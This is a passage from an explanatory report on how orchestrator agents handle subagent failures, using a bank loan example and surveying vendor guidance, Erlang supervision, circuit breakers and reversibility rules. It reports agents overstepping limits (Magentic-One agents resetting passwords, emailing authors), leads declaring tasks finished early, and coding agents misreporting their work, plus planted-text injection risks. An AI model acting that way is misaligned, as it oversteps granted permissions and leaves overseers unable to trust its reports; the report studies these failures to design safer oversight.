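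For now, a person should sign off on what caused a failure, though software can shorten the investigation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends this arrangement, with automated systems ranking the likely steps and retrieving similar cases. It allows a provisional automatic label for minor, temporary failures, and warns that asking several models does not by itself make the answer reliable.

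### How an unrecorded takeover changes the answer

Suppose the scoring tool times out and the risk subagent reports this. The orchestrator estimates the risk itself, overlooks one of the applicant's debts and arrives at 4 per cent, when the tool would have returned 7 per cent. The compliance reviewer passes the file, the officer approves the loan, and the bank finds the mistake a year later.

| Question | If the bank has a record of the takeover | If the takeover left no record |
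|---|---|---|
| What produced the 4 per cent? | The orchestrator's estimate | Apparently the scoring tool |
| Which agent neglected its duty? | The orchestrator, which overlooked the debt | Apparently the risk subagent |
| Who answers to the regulator? | The bank | The bank |
| What did the officer approve? | An estimate, if the draft said so | Apparently a valid score |
| What will the bank repair? | The tool's timeouts and the rules for estimates | A calculation that was never wrong |

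The bank is answerable in both cases, but without the record it looks for the fault in the wrong place. It might rerun the scoring tool, get 7 per cent and conclude that the tool gives inconsistent results. It might then replace the tool or make a claim against its supplier. Meanwhile, the orchestrator would go on making estimates.

Better attribution software would not help much, because it can only choose among recorded steps. The orchestrator's estimate is the decisive mistake under TraceElephant's rule, but it was not recorded. Sun's formula has a similar problem. In the takeover, the orchestrator kept all the authority over the risk calculation, so α₂ was zero and the orchestrator's share was 0.8. An auditor who did not know this would still set α₂ to 0.5 and assign half of that share to the subagent.

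A complete record does not settle every dispute about blame either. If the tool had worked, the loan would have been refused, so someone applying the earliest-step rule could still blame the timeout, even though the subagent reported it honestly. The bank should therefore ask separately who had the duty to act after the report. The orchestrator could still have left the line empty or asked an analyst, but it chose to estimate.

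### What should a takeover record hold?

TraceElephant shows that tracing a failure depends heavily on what was recorded. Its entries include what each agent received and wrote, along with tool calls, instructions and the system's design. When the researchers removed the inputs and this background information, the share of faulty steps correctly identified fell from 30 to 17 per cent. They also estimate that at least 21 per cent of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed from the agents' outputs alone.

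A takeover needs some further entries, because the overseer has to reconstruct both the original failure and the substitute:

| Entry | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| Original assignment | The text sent to the risk subagent, with the time and the subagent's permissions |
| Failure as it arrived | The timeout message itself, not the orchestrator's summary of it |
| Earlier attempts | Two retries, with their results |
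| Decision to take over | The orchestrator's model and version, and the rule or person that allowed the takeover |
| Inputs | Each income and debt figure, with the document it came from |
| Work done | Tool calls, intermediate results and the method of estimation |
| Substitute result | "4 per cent", labelled as an estimate made without the bank's tool |
| Recipients | The compliance reviewer and the officer, with the exact wording each of them saw |
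| Checks and approvals | Who approved what, when, and what alternatives they had |
| Answerable party | The organisation that stands behind the estimate, and any limit on its liability |
| Later corrections | The discovery of the missing debt, and everyone the bank told about it |

The inputs would show that a debt was missing from the estimate. The list of recipients would help the bank find every decision that relied on the estimate, and the wording would show whether the officer had a fair chance to object.

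The surrounding software should write as much of the log as possible, because an orchestrator that misreports its work to the user may also misreport it in the log. Yang and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in more than a third of coding agents' reports. The software can copy messages, times and tool results without input from the model. It can't observe why the orchestrator decided to take over, so the model has to supply that entry. An overseer should read the entry only as the model's own account, because a model's written reasoning does not always match what happens inside it, as Tomašev and colleagues note.

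A detailed record also creates risks. It contains the applicant's financial details, so the bank has to limit who can read it. It may also contain text that an attacker planted in an employer's letter. A language model that searches the record for the agent at fault therefore needs the same protection from untrusted text as the orchestrator does.

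## What rules exist, and how well do they decide hard cases?

A takeover record helps the bank afterwards, but during a failure the orchestrator needs a rule for what to do next. The makers of agent software provide parts of such a rule, mostly about retries and error messages. Engineers also have more general rules for failing components, some older than language models. Few rules from either source mention takeover.

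### Anthropic's products

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how Claude's Research feature recovers from errors. Restarting a long search is expensive, so the system saves regular checkpoints and resumes from the point of failure. Ordinary code handles the retries. If a tool keeps failing, the system notifies the agent and lets it adapt. Anthropic found that this works surprisingly well.

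The lead agent starts three to five subagents at once and waits for all of them to finish. It then decides whether it needs more research and, if so, can start new subagents, so the built-in remedy for a poor result is to delegate again. Waiting keeps coordination simple, but one slow subagent can delay the whole system, and the lead agent cannot correct a subagent while it is running.

The lead may do small amounts of work itself. Its prompt, quoted in *Anthropic*, a note on the system (Willison, 2025), allows quick initial investigation but adds, "Leave any extensive tool calls to the subagents." The quoted instructions cover the start of a task, not what to do when a subagent fails. If an orchestrator applied them after a failure, it could look up one missing date but not repeat a long search.

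According to Anthropic, Claude Code flags server errors and marks a subagent's output as partial when the subagent reaches its turn limit. The orchestrator can then resume the subagent with its full history. Subagents can send the user permission requests but not questions, so the user learns of a subagent's uncertainty only if the orchestrator reports it.

Claude Code also has an experimental feature called agent teams, in which a lead session coordinates several independent sessions. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* says the lead sometimes starts doing the tasks itself instead of waiting for its teammates, and suggests telling it to wait. No teammate has failed in such cases, so the lead may duplicate work in progress. The lead can also declare the team finished while tasks remain open. If a teammate stops after an error, Anthropic advises giving it further instructions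 or starting a replacement.

Third-party guides from Proxify and claudefa.st (*Agent Teams Controls*) describe a "delegate mode" that keeps the lead from doing the work itself by limiting it to coordination tools. According to Proxify, the lead frequently does tasks itself without this mode. Anthropic's current guide to agent teams does not mention it, so a developer can't count on it.

A developer can get a similar effect by restricting the main session's tools. In Anthropic's example, a coordinator can start two kinds of subagent, read files, and run commands. It has no editing tool, but it could still change a file from the command line. A strict version would remove the command line too, and the coordinator would then need a subagent even to run a test.

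### OpenAI, Microsoft and the A2A protocol

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, an orchestrator can call another agent as a tool and wait for the result. It can also hand the conversation over to the other agent, which then answers the user directly. After a handover, no orchestrator is waiting for a result, so the agent that took over has to report its own failure.

When an agent called as a tool crashes, the SDK by default sends the orchestrator an error message that includes the words "Please try again". The developer can change this message or have the error stop the program. Retrying makes sense when a search service is overloaded, but it is a bad idea when a payment may already have gone through.

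Microsoft's Magentic-One builds replanning into the orchestrator. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe an orchestrator with four subagents, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The process works as follows:

1. The orchestrator lists the facts it has, the facts it needs and its educated guesses, then writes a plan.
2. After each step, it checks whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself and whether it is making progress. It then picks the next subagent and writes its instruction.
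3. A counter goes up whenever the team repeats itself or stalls.
4. When the counter passes a limit (two in the experiments), the orchestrator revises its list of facts and writes a new plan.
5. When the task is complete, or the time or number of attempts runs out, the orchestrator reports an answer or its best guess.

A best guess makes sense on a benchmark, where an empty answer scores nothing, but in a loan file it would need to be clearly labeled as a guess.

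The researchers also removed subagents to see how the others would manage. When no subagent could run code, the file-reading subagent read the program and predicted its output. Similarly, an orchestrator might estimate a risk score because it cannot run the bank's tool.

Some other improvisations went too far. When a website suspended the team's account after repeated failed logins, some agents tried to reset the password. Others tried to recruit human help by posting on social media or emailing a textbook's authors. The stall counter determines when the orchestrator should change course, but not which alternatives it may use.

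Google introduced A2A in 2025 as a protocol for agents built by different companies. It gives each task a state, so an orchestrator can distinguish between situations that a plain error message blurs:

| State | Meaning | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | The agent could not finish | The scoring tool crashed |
| Rejected | The agent declined the task | The account is in another person's name |
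| Input required | The agent needs information | The assignment does not name the applicant |
| Authorisation required | The agent needs permission | The officer's approval is missing |
| Completed | The agent considers the task done | A score of 3 per cent, right or wrong |

A2A's task states include submitted, working, completed, failed and cancelled. An orchestrator that has lost its connection can ask for the task's current state. A finished task cannot restart, so another attempt has to be a new task, and the failed one stays in the history. But A2A leaves the orchestrator to decide how to respond, and the state is only what the other agent declares, so a score based on the wrong tax return can still be marked "completed".

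### An orchestrator that may only coordinate

Some developers forbid takeover altogether. Awesome Copilot's *gem-orchestrator* (2026), a prompt from a community collection of extensions for GitHub Copilot, makes the orchestrator "a pure coordinator" that must never read, write, edit, run or analyse anything. Even the simplest task goes to a subagent. After a failure, the orchestrator has to follow a fixed procedure:

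1. It asks a debugging subagent for a diagnosis before any retry.
2. It adds the diagnosis to the new assignment and retries, up to three times.
3. After the third failure, it marks the task as blocked and escalates to the user. The prompt adds, "Never silently skip".
4. It logs every failure, and its status report lists each blocked task with the reason and the waiting time.

This is the clearest published answer on takeover, and it rules out both disclosed and hidden compensation for a subagent's failure. It is less clear about doubtful results. If confidence is below 0.85, the orchestrator may go through two rounds of self-criticism and must then "proceed or escalate", with no guidance on which. A task that fails intermittently counts as complete, with a "flaky" label. That may be acceptable for a software test, but a bank would not want to complete a loan file with a score that changes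 from one run to the next.

Awesome Copilot's *rug-orchestrator* (2026) contains the same ban but gives the orchestrator tools for editing files and running commands, so the ban works only if the model obeys it. In Lim and Neo's tests, one model sometimes tried to break a similar rule, so removing the tools would be more reliable.

According to Awesome Copilot, the RUG prompt imposes its ban because the orchestrator's context window is limited. This is a good reason not to read hundreds of files, but a weak one for refusing to read a single page, and it will become weaker as models handle longer texts. The bank has unrelated reasons for keeping the orchestrator out of compliance and payment, namely independence and permission.

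Another version of Awesome Copilot's *gem-orchestrator* also bars generic and fallback subagents, so the orchestrator can give a task only to the subagent named in the plan. This keeps the orchestrator from choosing a bad substitute, but one broken subagent then blocks its task until someone changes the plan. Nobody seems to have measured how many tasks such bans leave unfinished.

### What do developers expect of their models?

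Anthropic and OpenAI also publish general accounts of how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), an orchestrator instructs its subagents the way an operator or user instructs Claude, and it treats what they send back as information, not as instructions. If an agent passes on an approval that it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone gave the approval.

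The constitution also covers obstacles in long tasks, such as a failed test or a denied permission. Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of reasoning that would let it finish some version of the task. Claude may report that it sees no way to do the task as specified, which Anthropic considers much better than bypassing a safeguard. Claude should be honest about what it did, what it did not do, and how confident it is.

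OpenAI's Model Spec likewise gives no authority by default to instructions in a tool's output. Since September 2025, it has required a "scope of autonomy", an understanding between the model and its principal about which subgoals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. The model should not let this scope grow by delegating subgoals to other agents. It should also avoid unexpected side effects and prefer reversible actions.

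Both documents rule out presenting the orchestrator's 4 per cent estimate as the output of the bank's tool, but neither settles whether the orchestrator should make an estimate and label it as one. That depends on whether the bank's request permits estimates, and the bank may never have considered the question.

If the orchestrator treats a subagent's output as information, it does not have to obey a compliance reviewer's "no" merely because the reviewer wrote it. The verdict binds the orchestrator only if the bank says so in the orchestrator's own instructions, which is another reason to enforce the verdict in the payment system.

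### Restart the worker, then pass the failure up

Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed in the 1980s for telephone exchanges, has an older answer. An Erlang system consists of many small processes. Some are workers, and others are supervisors, which only start, watch and restart the processes below them. Together they form a supervision tree:

1. A worker crashes, and its supervisor receives a signal.
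2. The supervisor starts a fresh copy of the worker. It may also restart other workers that depended on the one that crashed.
3. The supervisor counts its restarts. By default it allows one within five seconds, and developers can change both numbers.
4. If the workers crash more often than that, the supervisor stops all of them and then itself.
5. The supervisor above treats this as a crash of its own. It restarts the whole group or, once it reaches its own limit, shuts down too.

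A supervisor never does a worker's job. This keeps the supervisor's code simple, so it is likely to keep running when more complicated parts fail. An orchestrator that follows this rule also keeps the failed task's files out of its context.

Restarting works when the fault is temporary. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), the computer scientist Jim Gray reported that only one of 132 software faults in a set of error logs was the kind that recurs reliably on a second attempt. Restarting may work less often for agents. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, three of the five planted faults persisted however often the model retried, although the researchers had designed those three to persist.

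The rule also depends on workers crashing when something is wrong. Erlang programmers follow the motto "let it crash", because a process that continues with bad data can spread the damage. Language models often continue anyway and finish with a confident message, so the supervisor gets no signal that something went wrong.

Restart limits at different levels multiply. If a supervisor allows three restarts, a worker that always crashes will start four times. If the supervisor above also allows three, that sequence can happen four times, for 16 starts. If the worker calls a broken tool four times before each crash, the tool receives 64 calls. A bank that sets a limit of three for each agent may get far more attempts than it intended.

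### Stop calling what keeps failing

A circuit breaker limits calls to a broken component across many tasks. Michael Nygard popularised the idea for software in the book *Release It!* (2007). The breaker sits between a component and its callers and has three states:

- **Closed:** calls go through, and the breaker counts failures.
- **Open:** after a set number of failures, the breaker refuses every call immediately.
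- **Half-open:** after a pause, the breaker lets one trial call through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes, and if it fails, the breaker opens again.

Suppose the scoring tool is down for an hour and 60 applications arrive. If each risk subagent tries three times and waits two minutes for each reply, the subagents spend six hours waiting in total. A breaker that opens after five timeouts and allows a trial call every ten minutes would cut this to about 20 minutes.

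The breaker can also detect that the tool is failing for every application, which an orchestrator handling only one cannot. Because it counts failures at the tool, they stay visible even when an orchestrator covers for them. A breaker in front of the tool would stop both the risk subagent and a second subagent that uses the same tool. If the breaker were in front of the risk subagent instead, the orchestrator could still try the second one and run into the same broken tool.

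While the breaker is open, the orchestrator could handle the 60 applications by waiting, making estimates or leaving the risk line empty, and the breaker does not determine which. It also counts only failures it can detect, so the wrong tax return would never open it.

Tomašev and colleagues use the same name for a different safeguard. Their "algorithmic circuit breaker" cancels an agent's permissions, along with those it has passed down the chain, if the agent's reputation drops suddenly or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour. In the bank, this would stop an orchestrator that had started sending payments itself.

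### Ask whether the action can be undone

Google DeepMind's framework for delegation bases the response on reversibility. As Tomašev and colleagues describe it, the process starts when monitoring detects a problem, such as a result that fails a check or an agent that stops responding:

1. The delegating agent looks for the cause and judges how quickly it has to respond.
2. It considers how much to change. It can adjust the subagent's settings, re-delegate the subtask or divide the whole task again.
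3. If the failed subtask is reversible, the system may re-delegate it automatically.
4. If the subtask is irreversible and highly critical, the system must stop at once or escalate to a person.

To keep a task from bouncing between barely qualified agents, the framework adds waiting periods and rising fees for frequent re-delegation.

The rule handles extreme cases better than intermediate ones. An acknowledgement email is irreversible but not critical, so neither step 3 nor step 4 applies if the agent that sends it fails. Reversibility can also change with time, since a risk score is harder to correct once the bank has paid out the loan. Even reading can be hard to classify, because an orchestrator that has opened a letter with a hidden instruction cannot undo having read it.

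The responses in step 2 do not include takeover. Elsewhere, though, Tomašev and colleagues accept that an agent might do a task itself, and suggest that short, low-stakes tasks with little uncertainty can skip their delegation procedure. For such tasks, negotiating and checking a delegation can take more effort than the work is worth.

### Four failures in the loan example

The table applies the three general rules and Awesome Copilot's coordination-only prompt to four failures:

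| Failure | Supervision tree | Circuit breaker | Reversibility rule | Coordination-only prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The records search times out | Restart it, and pass the failure up after the limit | Allow further calls until the breaker opens | May re-delegate automatically | Diagnose, retry, then escalate |
| The risk calculation returns a doubtful figure | No response, because nothing crashed | No response, because the call succeeded | May re-delegate if a check rejects the figure | Review it, then "proceed or escalate" |
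| The compliance reviewer crashes | Start a new reviewer | Allow further calls until the breaker opens | May re-delegate automatically | Diagnose, retry, then escalate |
| The payment agent stops responding and may have paid | Restart it, which may cause a second payment | Allow another call, with the same danger | Stop or ask a person | Diagnose, then retry, with the same danger |

**The records search times out.** Every rule allows a retry, and a duplicate search does no harm. The rules differ if the retries fail. Under a supervision tree or the coordination-only prompt, the orchestrator reports the problem to the officer even if it could have read the applicant's 12-page file itself. The lead prompt for Anthropic's Research feature would favor reading the file directly because the job is so small. GitHub's experience with Copilot CLI also suggests that banning direct work has a downside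 here and offers little protection, provided the orchestrator already has permission to read the file. None of the general rules determines how long to wait before treating a slow search as failed.

**The risk calculation returns a doubtful figure.** Suppose the score is 3 per cent, but the applicant has large debts. The two older rules do not apply, because they need an explicit failure signal. The bank can create one through contract-first decomposition, Tomašev and colleagues' term for delegating a task only if the delegating agent can verify the result precisely. For example, if the risk subagent must return the tax year with the score, a simple program can reject any score based on last year's tax return.

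The rules can be applied to a rejected score, although re-delegation will fail again if the tool is misconfigured. A figure that passes every check but still looks too low is harder. The behaviour documents support telling the officer about the doubt, but they don't specify how much doubt should lead the orchestrator to withhold the figure. The decision model described earlier could help set that threshold, but only if the bank can estimate how often such suspicions are right.

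**The compliance reviewer crashes.** The rules come closest to agreeing here, since a new reviewer would not overrule anybody. Having the orchestrator write the verdict itself would break a supervision tree's division of roles and the coordination-only prompt. The reversibility rule does not clearly forbid this, because the bank can withdraw a written verdict before it pays, so the bank also needs a separation-of-duties rule.

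Copying Erlang too literally could also let one unusual application stop the review of others. If it crashes every reviewer assigned to it, the supervisor will reach its restart limit and stop all its workers. The bank would do better to set that application aside for a human compliance officer and keep reviewing the rest.

**The payment agent stops responding after it may already have paid.** The rules differ most in this case. A restarted payment agent has no memory of the first attempt, so if the first payment went through, an ordinary retry pays the applicant twice. For a €20,000 loan with a 30 per cent chance that the money has already left, retrying without checking overpays by €6,000 on average.

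Only the reversibility rule recognises the danger. But "stop or ask a person" is incomplete, because the officer doesn't know whether the bank has paid either. Asking the payment system is a separate action that changes nothing, so the orchestrator can do it automatically if it has permission to read payment records:

1. It looks for a payment with this loan's reference number.
2. If the payment exists, it records the task as done and notes that the agent never confirmed it.
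3. If the payment system confirms that it has neither paid nor queued the money, the payment subagent can try again with the same reference number. The system must refuse a second payment under that number, in case the first request arrives late.
4. If the system cannot give a clear answer, the orchestrator stops and asks the officer.

Engineers call an operation "idempotent" when repeating it has no further effect. A payment is idempotent, and so safe to retry, if the bank's system won't process the same reference number twice. The bank has to build this check before anything fails, because an orchestrator can't add it in the middle of a task.

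Stopping can also cause harm. If the applicant has to complete a house purchase by five o'clock, a missed payment may be as hard to undo as a double one. The reversibility rule treats inaction as the safe choice, so it works only if a person can respond before the deadline. A liability firebreak has the same weakness because it also halts the work until someone takes responsibility.

### Can an orchestrator report too much?

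Rules that end in escalation depend on someone reading the reports. Hospitals have found that people stop responding when most alarms mean nothing, a problem called alarm fatigue. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every monitor alarm in five intensive care units over 31 days. The 77 beds produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including 187 audible ones per bed per day. Of 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms the researchers checked, 88.8 per cent were false.

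A bank could get similar proportions from a fairly good check. Suppose two of every 100 risk scores are wrong, and a check catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones. It also flags 13.9 per cent of the correct ones, the false-alarm rate of the judge that Dip and colleagues tested. On average, the officer would receive about 15 warnings per 100 applications, and fewer than two would be real. After eight false alarms, an officer might not look closely at the next warning.

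The comparison has limits, because a bedside alarm interrupts a nurse, while an officer can read a line in a draft when convenient. The experienced users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed also rated needless questions as mild failures. But they rated single incidents, and the danger of alarm fatigue is that after many harmless interruptions, people may ignore a serious one.

Besides reporting less often, a system can reduce the burden by combining reports and choosing where they appear. A retry that works can go into the operator's log. If the scoring tool is down, the circuit breaker can send one notice about the outage instead of 60 about individual applications. An estimate that replaces a score should appear on the risk line, where the officer is already looking. The system can then interrupt people only for cases that cannot wait, such as a payment with an unknown outcome.

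Better checks also help. If the false-alarm rate in the example fell from 13.9 to 2 per cent, nearly half of the warnings would be real. The bank might achieve this by having a program compare the income figures before it consults a language model.

### Leaving a marked gap

The orchestrator can deliver something between a complete draft and a bare failure notice. Joe Armstrong, one of Erlang's designers, argued in a 2003 thesis that a system that cannot perform its task should try a simpler one, and keep simplifying if that fails too. An orchestrator that cannot prepare a full loan draft may still be able to deliver the applicant's records and a list of what is missing.

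How useful this is depends on which part is missing. Without a risk score, the compliance reviewer can still check the applicant's identity and documents, but not whether the loan is within the 5 per cent limit. An analyst who receives the verified income and debts can start on the missing score at once. But if the records search failed, there may be almost nothing to deliver, because every later part depends on it.

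The missing score also has to stay visible at each handoff. A covering note can get lost, and an empty field is riskier because some programs treat a blank as zero. Zero is below the bank's risk limit, so an application with no score would pass. The risk line should hold an explicit marker, such as "not calculated: scoring tool unavailable since 10:40", and the approval software should not continue until someone replaces it.

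Even when a missing number is marked as missing, the officer may feel pressure to type in a plausible one if the analyst is away and the form cannot go forward without it. The officer would then have taken over the analyst's work without disclosing it, and the bank would have no record of where the figure came from. To prevent this, the form needs a way to postpone the decision and a separate field for a manual estimate that shows who made it and how.
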